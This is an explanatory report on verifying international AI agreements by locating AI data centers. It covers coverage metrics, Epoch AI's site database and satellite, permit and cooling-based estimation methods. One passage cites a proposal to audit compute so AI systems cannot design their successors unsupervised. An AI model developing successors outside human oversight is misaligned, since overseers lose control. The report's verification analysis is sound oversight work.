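# Monitoring coverage of global AI compute: finding undeclared data centers with satellites, power-grid data and inspectors

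## What has to be located, and what does "coverage" mean?

Monitoring AI compute means finding out where the world's AI chips are, how many there are and who controls them. AI chips are processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, industrial buildings (often several to a campus) with their own substations, cooling plant and backup generators. If a state or company agrees to report its data centers to a monitoring body, those it reports are declared sites. An undeclared site is one it should have reported but did not, whether or not anyone is deliberately hiding it.

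Large training runs have needed thousands of chips close together because the chips have to keep exchanging data. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, over many thousands of steps. The chips split the training data between them, and at each step they must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can start. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is two terabytes. A line carrying 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds to move that much, during which the chips may sit idle. Inside one building, thousands of short cables in parallel move the data far faster.

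The constraint has loosened somewhat, as companies link separate campuses with dedicated fibre and researchers develop training methods that exchange data less often. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, allows for this by counting chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. It defines a cluster as the computing equipment and a data center as the facility that hosts it.

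### Why the location matters

A state that limits its own AI training while a rival carries on puts itself at a disadvantage and gains nothing, so it will want to know what the rival is doing before it signs an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell if the others comply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are early enough to appear before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a violation would very probably be detected.

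Deterrence has the same requirement. For a serious violation, Baker and colleagues list penalties ranging from sanctions to cyber and physical attacks. A government can't easily justify sanctions over a site it only suspects, and it can't attack a site without knowing its location. A list of declared sites could also be used as a target list. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. The precedent helps, though data centers, unlike missile bases, can't threaten retaliation.

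Export controls already depend on where chips are, even without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US. Enforcing such a rule means knowing whether the chips stayed in the building named on the application and who is renting them. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme for arms exports, as a model. Its officials check a transaction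 before licensing it, before shipment and after delivery.

### From a training run to megawatts

Rules on training usually set a limit in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps (the literature writes FLOP, for floating-point operation). Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. A monitor can't photograph an operation, so the limit has to become a number of chips, a quantity of electricity and a length of time:

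days = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a large run. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other overheads. It comes to roughly 1.3 kilowatts per H100 once the rest of the server has taken its share. A run of 10^26 operations then looks like this:

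| Chips | IT power | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | about 29 days | about 90 GWh |
| 10,000 | about 13 MW | about 290 days | about 90 GWh |

The energy is the same in both rows because the work is the same. The smaller site is harder to notice, but it has to go unnoticed for ten times as long.

All of these figures depend on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the large site needs 39 days instead of 29. A chip that does twice the work per watt halves the power needed for the same computation, so a threshold set in megawatts today will allow more computation every year. Baker and colleagues conclude from this trend, along with the growing supply of chips and better algorithms, that holding the world below a fixed amount of compute indefinitely is probably not viable, and that verification is better suited to overseeing whatever the frontier is at the time.

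Their own threshold for "large-scale" is thousands of high-end chips working for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations and draw 6.5 MW. They add that it may be practical to set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. That would greatly change what a monitor has to look for, because even 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW at the same power per chip.

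To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases its H100-equivalent on 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. Most modern AI chips show a similar doubling, so for them the choice of precision hardly matters. But a chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit and is no faster in 8-bit counts as only half an H100-equivalent. Using the 8-bit speed to estimate the length of a 16-bit run is also a mistake, and for the large site in the table it gives 14 days instead of 29.

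### Declared and undeclared clusters

Baker and colleagues took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, and adapted it to AI. Owners of large clusters declare what they own and what they use it for, and a verifier checks the declarations. For declared uses, the verifier checks whether the company really trained the model it described and whether that model complies with the rules. The verifier also looks for undeclared uses. A company might run an unreported job on a cluster the verifier knows about, or have a cluster the verifier has never heard of.

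Satellites, grid measurements and searches by inspectors are useful here mainly for finding unknown clusters. Baker and colleagues stress that knowing a data center exists is very different from knowing what it computes. Auditing the work of known clusters requires other tools, such as security features in the chips or devices that record the traffic between them. Baker and colleagues also distinguish an undeclared cluster that stands alone from one inside a known data center. This matters because an image of a known campus will not show which halls the owner did not declare.

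It might seem that good auditing of declared clusters could make up for poor searching elsewhere. Mostly it can't. A violator who wants to avoid being caught will choose whichever route carries the least risk, so the chance of detection for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest check. If auditors would catch 95% of violations at declared clusters and searchers would find only 30% of undeclared ones, the system offers about 30%. (Baker and colleagues note an exception, where someone adds up small violations of several kinds. They suggest allowing for it by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the overall limit.)

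Baker and colleagues class satellite images, along with open-source information, as a less robust supplement to six main layers of verification. Three of those layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They based this ranking on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, in a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review. The ranking is therefore informed judgement, and nobody has yet tested it against a hidden site.

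Wasil and colleagues similarly distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, then sort ten detection methods by whose cooperation each needs. National technical means need no cooperation from the inspected state. In arms control, the term usually refers to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Wasil and colleagues extend it to whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence, so claims about what "national technical means" can find may refer to different sets of methods.

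### Where policy stands in late 2026

*Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, compares eight policy proposals and treats detecting hidden capacity as the sub-problem that determines whether they can be enforced. It suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which enforcement fails. That point depends heavily on the smallest site a monitor can find. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most compute, to keep AI systems from designing their successors unsupervised. The inspectors would need to know which buildings to visit.

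So far, governments have only held talks. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side, and they differ in small ways. The US text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and the United States promised the next exchange "by" November, while China said "in" November.

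On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected it to bring an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, along with the incident channel. Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

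On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. None of these accounts mentions a commitment to verify anything or to declare data centers, and none mentions a November session of the dialogue apart from the leaders' meeting. VOA reports that Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests he has little interest in an international inspectorate. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

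Domestic commitments don't fill the gap. Six US companies that signed a White House accord are to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists their duties, which concern model safety and internal controls, and a company could meet all of them without telling anyone where its chips are. Trump's remark on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad might matter more to a monitor because, if it became policy, it would change which countries hold the hardware.

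### Four meanings of coverage

People who say that monitoring "covers" some percentage of AI compute may mean very different things, and their figures for the same country can be far apart. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, and a monitor's satellites photograph 95% of its land every month. The monitor has a list of 40 known data centers, regularly checks 38 of them, and has worked out that the 40 together hold 600,000 H100-equivalents. The other 400,000 are in two undeclared sites of 100,000 each and twenty of 10,000 each. The satellites have photographed all of these sites many times, but no analyst has recognised them as data centers. Each month, the monitor has a 20% chance of recognising any particular large undeclared site and a 2% chance of recognising any particular small one.

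| Meaning of "coverage" | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of land watched | 95% |
| Share of known sites watched | 95% |
| Share of compute located | 60% |
| Probability of finding a given 130 MW site within a year | 93% |
| Probability of finding a given 13 MW site within a year | 22% |

The monitor could truthfully report 95% coverage without having located 40% of the country's compute. After a year of searching, it would still be missing an average of about 170,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in the small sites. Conversely, a monitor that searched only the 2% of land nearest to large substations would have 2% coverage by land area but might still locate most of the compute.

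The share of land watched is the least informative of these measures, because it counts land that has been photographed whether or not anyone understood the images. The share of known sites watched is useful for keeping track of declared clusters, but it cannot reveal an undeclared one because it leaves out sites that nobody knows about.

For an agreement, the probability of detection matters most, but it means little without a site size and a time period. The figure for a large site is 93%, but a run of 10^26 operations there takes 29 days, and the chance of finding the site within those 29 days is about 19%. A small site needs 290 days for the same run, and the chance of finding it in that time is about 17%. These two figures are close only because the example makes the monthly chance of detection proportional to size, and real detection may well not work that way. The example also overstates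 the chance of detection by treating each month as independent, when an analyst who mistakes a building for a warehouse in January will probably make the same mistake in February. On the other hand, the site has to be built before training starts, which gives the monitor extra months to look.

A detection probability should also be reported with the number of false alarms, which are sites flagged as possible undeclared data centers that turn out to be something else. Any monitor can raise its detection rate by flagging every large building with a lot of cooling equipment, but it will then have too few inspectors to check them all, or the host country will lose patience with the inspections.

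Share of compute located comes closest to what people usually want to know, but calculating it requires a total. The total is given in the invented country, but in the real world someone has to estimate it. The most direct method is chip accounting, which compares the number of AI chips made with the number located to bound how many are missing. This is easier because chip manufacturing is concentrated. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Any error in the total still changes the result. If the invented country really had 1.2 million H100-equivalents, the monitor's 60% would be 50%, even though it had located exactly the same chips. Epoch's estimate of how much of the world's AI compute it has located is also a share of an estimated total.

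## How much of the world's AI compute can outsiders locate today?

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that Epoch had located 46% of the world's deployed AI compute by 3 December 2026. This is the best public figure, and because Epoch works from news, public records and commercial satellite images, it is a fair guide to what outsiders can find without legal powers or spies. The 90% interval is very wide, from 30% to 79%, so the share Epoch has not located could be as little as a fifth or as much as 70%.

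### How Epoch gets to 46%

The calculation is a simple division:

coverage = compute at located sites ÷ compute implied by chip sales

To calculate the share of AI compute that outsiders can locate, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each site in H100-equivalents, adds up the sites, and divides the sum by a total based on a second database, which covers chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that this database estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage.

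| Date | Sites in the database | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| End of March 2026 | – | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Early December 2026 | about 99 | 46% |

The first row is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered only American sites. For March, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the located compute at 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. The September figures are from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the count of 99 is from the site list Epoch AI had online at the end of November. Between September and December, Epoch added about 13 sites, but its coverage rose by only two percentage points. The world's stock of chips keeps growing, so an unchanged list would cover a smaller share of it every month.

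Epoch's 15% is the share of the world's AI compute that it had found. Its launch post counts about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at its 13 sites, against roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. (The rounded numbers give 17%.) At least one press report reversed the figure. *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, a TechSpot article by Jacobs, describes the 15% as a "hidden subset" of facilities too obscure for any news story or database, which would mean Epoch had already located 85%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's own sentence and reports the figure correctly.

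Most of the uncertainty in the 46% share presumably comes from mistakes that affect many sites at once, or from the chip total, rather than from separate errors at individual sites. Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the errors at 99 sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would be right to within about 10%. The published interval is much wider, allowing the share to be about 1.5 times lower or 1.7 times higher than 46%.

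The type of chip is one possible source of error. Epoch usually doesn't know which chips a site holds, so it infers them from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can greatly distort the estimate of a site's compute. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), needs about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia needs about 2.1. A megawatt at Colossus 2 therefore supports about two and a half times as much compute as a megawatt at the Huawei site.

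The denominator, the world's total installed compute, depends on when chips are counted as installed. Epoch assumes they are installed one quarter after they are sold. The world's stock grew by roughly a million H100-equivalents a month between late 2025 and March 2026, so an error of one quarter in that lag would shift the March total by about 15%.

The database also leaves some compute out by design. With some exceptions, Epoch includes only data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, and it mostly adds the largest first. Its 99 sites average about 160 MW of IT power, and the five biggest account for 28% of the total. Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Because the database favors large sites, the 46% figure does not measure the chance of finding a 13 MW site.

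### How researchers find a site

Epoch usually first learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organisations' databases or its own earlier list of computing clusters, and rarely from a satellite image. Its earlier list already included the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch heard of the Goodnight data center from the data provider Aterio, and of Amazon's new sites in Mississippi from the New York Times.

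A lead often gives a county rather than an address. In the Amazon case it was Madison County, so analysts searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When such a search fails, Epoch uses AI tools to look for documents that give a precise address. Searches sometimes also reveal other companies' data centers nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, analysts found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

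An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit lists the generators and the capacity of each, and the application may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but it is increasingly lower at the largest AI data centers, so Epoch has to check it against other evidence.

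Companies voluntarily disclose a surprising amount about their data centers. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in an impact report. Elon Musk has posted about his own data centers on X. MISO, a grid operator, has reported large new customers.

Images then show when construction started and finished. They also show how much cooling equipment is outside, which Epoch uses to estimate IT power. When Epoch has several sources, it compares them. For Abilene it had six, which put each building's total power, including cooling, between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

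In nearly all of Epoch's published examples, a written record of the site existed before an analyst looked at an image of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings may look too generic. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the two views are not fully independent. If this conclusion is right, public coverage depends more on how much each country publishes than on satellites.

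### Where public records are thin

The United States has extensive public records and commercial directories of data centers. Local governments typically put permits online, although 404 Media notes that state and local laws vary and not all construction records are public. Pew Research Center used a commercial directory, Data Center Map, to count more than 1,500 new US data centers of all kinds in some stage of development in February 2026. Epoch's list has 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

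Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its list, but the list is still mostly American, partly because much of the hardware is in the United States. The country has 54% of the capacity of the world's very large data centers, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

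Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database in September were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the database that attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. A government-affiliated Chinese institute counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). The gap is large, although three out of 250 isn't a coverage rate, because many of the 250 may be small or may never open.

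Researchers trying to locate data centers in China run into practical obstacles. Architecture of Territory's *The Production of Cloud* (2026), an atlas from ETH Zurich, lists Chinese websites that don't open from abroad, satellite images that are blurred or don't line up with street maps, and little infrastructure data on Baidu Maps. The authorities do publish aggregate figures. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* uses data from a state research institute on how data centers are distributed among the provinces, with Hebei and Guangdong at the top. Monitors can use a provincial ranking to decide where to look first, but not to identify individual buildings.

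Epoch AI's work on Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows that outsiders can learn a lot from patchy records. The timeline in Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* begins with an official ceremony and land clearing in October 2023. Epoch judged the first building operational in June 2025, partly because smears of colour on the cooling fans showed that they were turning. For another building, it started from a local government notice of a filing completed around 23 September 2026 and added three months for installing the servers. It estimates the whole site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch has also used images to follow a second site in the region, which *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists at 221 MW.

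Work like this barely changes the global percentage. Epoch AI's list of 27 November put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and by the end of the month Epoch had raised the figure to 1.48 million. The increase was more than four times Horinger's compute. A database could cover much of the world's compute while missing most of a particular country's, so an agreement between two rivals needs a coverage figure for each country. Calculating one for China would require a national total, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership data does not explicitly model chips smuggled into the mainland.

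Southeast Asia and the Gulf have large sites but little public documentation. DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, ranked fifth in the world by IT power on Epoch's list of 27 November, at 473 MW. But the list's summary names only one other site outside the United States, also in Malaysia. The Federation of American Scientists classes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, along with China, as lower-transparency countries where satellite monitoring would be particularly useful.

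### Who operates the data centers abroad

Beyond what is in public records, a data center's operator knows how many chips are inside and who rents them, and the operator is often a foreign company. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries, excluding the United States, and catalogued 775 data center projects in 123 of them, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. US companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects disclose their chips. Among projects reported to involve AI, US companies' share of investment value is 56%.

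The US government may be able to obtain records without going through the host country's permit office, because American law can compel US companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records of compute use and verify what their AI customers say about it. They estimate that US jurisdiction could extend to about 76% of the world's compute, made up of the 54% of capacity on American soil and 48% of the remainder.

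That estimate is probably too high for AI compute. The 54% covers very large data centers in general, and the 775 projects underrepresent China, where American operators are rarer. The researchers also started by asking an AI search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects" or partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured publicised schemes with famous American partners. But they could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment, and some of those unidentified operators will turn out to be American. The data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom.

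A legal claim to the records also doesn't guarantee a list of chips. The host government may contest the claim, and an international monitoring body would see the records only if the US government shared them. For a US monitor watching China, the records would be most useful for tracking Chinese companies' rental of computing power overseas, which the November 2026 export rules address. They would reveal little about data centers that Chinese companies run in China.

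### When announcements and permits are wrong

Even plentiful documents can be misleading. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data center builder, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the UAE. The Federation of American Scientists confirmed this with a satellite image from the day before the announcement. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework seems to have neared completion only around August. The Federation notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then later said an initial phase would be complete in December 2026. A monitor who relied on the first date would have credited the UAE with the site's 100 MW over a year too early.

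The permits for xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis understated the number of gas turbines there. They covered 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The Federation notes that satellite images could also have revealed the surplus. This matters because monitors could not count on being able to fly a plane over an uncooperative country.

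Two well-documented sites are too few to show how often documents are wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center construction sites* reports an estimate from a larger sample by SynMax, which compares satellite images with permits, public statements and interviews. The companies building the sites deny that they are behind schedule.

A count of 37 AI data centers under construction worldwide in 2026, also attributed to the Federation, does not appear in its report. The count comes from *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, an AI-generated page on gentic.news. The page's figures are inconsistent. It gives the largest site as 1.2 GW and the total as more than 48 GW, but 37 sites of at most 1.2 GW each could total no more than 44.4 GW.

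### Uncatalogued is not the same as concealed

If the total was at least as high in December as in March, the 54% outside Epoch's database is more than 10 million H100-equivalents. That figure does not measure hidden compute, because much of it is probably in older or smaller data centers that Epoch has not tried to catalogue, or in countries where it has only begun to look. Epoch's share tripled in 13 months, partly because companies opened more large sites and partly because Epoch extended its list, which began with 13 entries, to sites that had not been hidden.

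Some of the places with the fewest public records are openly advertised. Inner Mongolia is one of China's eight national computing hubs, and The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes a technology park there with wide boulevards named after Apple and Huawei. Other projects are only partly documented. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is reportedly planning a site of about one gigawatt in the same region, but The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes this to people familiar with the project, not to the company.

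A major power's intelligence agencies have very likely located more AI compute than the public has, because they can supplement Epoch's database with their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Nobody outside those agencies knows how much more they have located, or whether the extra coverage is in the countries where public records are worst.

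## What can satellites see, and what do they miss?

A state can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without permission, so satellites are most useful for monitoring the countries that publish least about their data centers. Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, thermal satellites record heat from buildings and the ground, and radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. No satellite can count the chips inside a building, so analysts have to estimate the number from what stands outside it.

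### Optical, thermal and radar images

An image's resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free optical images at 10 metres and pass over most places about every five days. The best commercial images reach 30 centimetres or finer. A building with a floor area of 2,000 square metres fills 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and about 22,000 in a 30 cm image. In the Sentinel-2 image, an analyst can see that someone has cleared land or put up a large roof, but can't make out the machinery beside it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends at least 50 cm for recognising a data center's equipment, and the small fans on some cooling units show up clearly only at 30 cm or better.

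Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. One cloudy day makes little difference, because a building will still be there on the next clear day. But in very rainy regions, the gaps between usable images can be long.

Thermal satellites also work at night and can help show whether equipment is running. The thermal sensor on Landsat 8, a US government satellite, has a resolution of 100 metres, so a single pixel would cover the 2,000-square-metre building and four times as much other ground. The British company SatVu offers thermal images at 3.5 metres. Cloud blocks the view of thermal sensors too. Alfouly (2026), in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, explains that water droplets and ice crystals absorb heat radiation from the ground and re-emit it at the temperature of the cloud top. Thin cloud is harder to notice in the data because it lowers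 the reading without making it obviously wrong.

Radar works through cloud and in the dark (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026), so a monitor could use it to follow construction through a rainy season. Radar records shapes and surfaces, not heat, so it can't show whether a cooling unit is on. There is little evidence of how well it would pick out data centers. The closest example is software for finding oil and gas platforms in radar images (*Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, 2025), but a steel platform surrounded by water is a much easier target than one large roof among many.

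| Type of image | Resolution | Repeat time | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | About 5 days | Cleared land, new roofs | Cloud, darkness, no detail |
| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | To order | Cooling units, generators, substations | Cloud, darkness, cost |
| Free thermal (Landsat 8) | 100 m | 16 days | Whether a very large site is warmer than its surroundings | Cloud, very coarse |
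| Commercial thermal (SatVu) | 3.5 m | To order | Which cooling units and transformers are warm | Cloud, few satellites |
| Free radar (Sentinel-1) | About 20 m | 6–12 days | Large structures going up | No heat, little detail |

### What marks an AI data center

Epoch AI looks for external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation in satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside, as rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. The generators look like a line of containers along the side of the building, without fans and sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation connects the site to the grid, and even a data center that starts on its own gas turbines will almost always get a grid connection eventually.

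The features vary by country. American substations are usually open grey slabs holding transformers and cables. In China they are often inside buildings, and the Federation notes that hot, dry countries such as the UAE may also put theirs indoors. An analyst who had learned from American examples could easily overlook an indoor substation.

Other buildings share some of these features. A warehouse may have the same large, flat, pale roof, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges where a data center would have machinery. Factories have substations, and hospitals have both chillers and backup generators. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out because it also fills large buildings with hot computers. It may not have generators, though, because it can stop when the power fails. An ordinary cloud data center can have all three features and hardly any AI chips, so an analyst can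 correctly identify a data center and still raise a false alarm.

The amount of cooling relative to a building's size is a useful clue. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. It estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which would look very odd on a building that small.

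Cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data center from other buildings when the number of chips is small enough. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

### Searching widely, then looking closely

No monitor could afford to search a large country at 30 cm. The Federation puts commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one complete set would cost over $140 million even at the lowest price, and the monitor would need new sets regularly. SatVu's thermal images cover 16 square kilometres each, so covering China once would take about 600,000. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay by the square kilometre, but it still has to choose where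 to point them.

The usual solution is cueing, which uses a cheap, wide search to choose where to aim an expensive, precise one. A monitor could compare free Sentinel-2 images taken a year apart, mark every large new clearing or roof, and order 30 cm images of only those places. If these showed the equipment expected at a data center, the monitor could order a thermal image to check whether the site was running. The first step costs very little. In a webinar, the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an American advocacy group, taught community campaigners to search whole counties for data center construction with free images and software.

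But a wide search misses data centers that don't show the sign it looks for. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 to measure plant cover at the 42 largest American data centers and found a detectable change from construction at only 19, so a search for vegetation loss alone would have missed more than half of them. Some of the others may have been built on land that was already bare, or before the satellites were launched.

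Satellite searches also produce false alarms. Manshausen trained software to find unreported heavy industry, first in images with 10 m resolution and then in 1.2 m images of the places it had flagged. The first stage was up to 94% accurate on test data but produced many false alarms when applied to a large region. The second stage left few enough detections for people to check, and 42% of them were correct. The search found five heavy industry sites that were missing from the training data.

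When data centers are rare, software that classifies buildings with 94% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are AI data centers, and the software classifies 94% of each kind correctly. It will flag 94 of the data centers and about 6,000 other buildings, so only one or two in every hundred flags will be right. Close-up images narrow this list to a manageable size.

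Automated detection has been tried at least once for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier published by Joshua Clymer in 2025 found every data center in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis and that nobody had deliberately hidden the sites. A monitor would also need to know how often such software mistakes a warehouse for a data center. The Federation is more sceptical and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", partly because it would need many training images. Clymer's result suggests that this view is too pessimistic for large, ordinary sites, but a test on a sample does not show that the software could search a whole country.

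### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Once an analyst has found a data center, the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its size, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. It fitted separate statistical models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The estimate includes a cooling overhead because the equipment has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers.

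Epoch's best example is one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building gives the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of heat removed, so the permit figure works out as:

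144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Both are for cooling capacity, and the building's IT power is somewhat lower. Epoch assumes by default that, for a company like Google, total power at peak is 1.2 times IT power, and cooling capacity is between the two. The IT power would therefore be between about 175 and 210 MW.

Even with an exact figure for IT power, an analyst could not determine how much computing the site can do. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 4.5 and power by a factor of only 1.7, because newer chips do more computing per watt. An analyst who counted cooling towers would detect only the increase in power.

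Most buildings are harder to estimate than the one in Omaha. According to product specifications, a unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model gives, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In others, it could compare the model only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's figures were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch's 80% margin is a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW for a site estimated at 100 MW.

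These figures probably make the model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted it after comparing it with the same reference data. The errors were larger before that adjustment.

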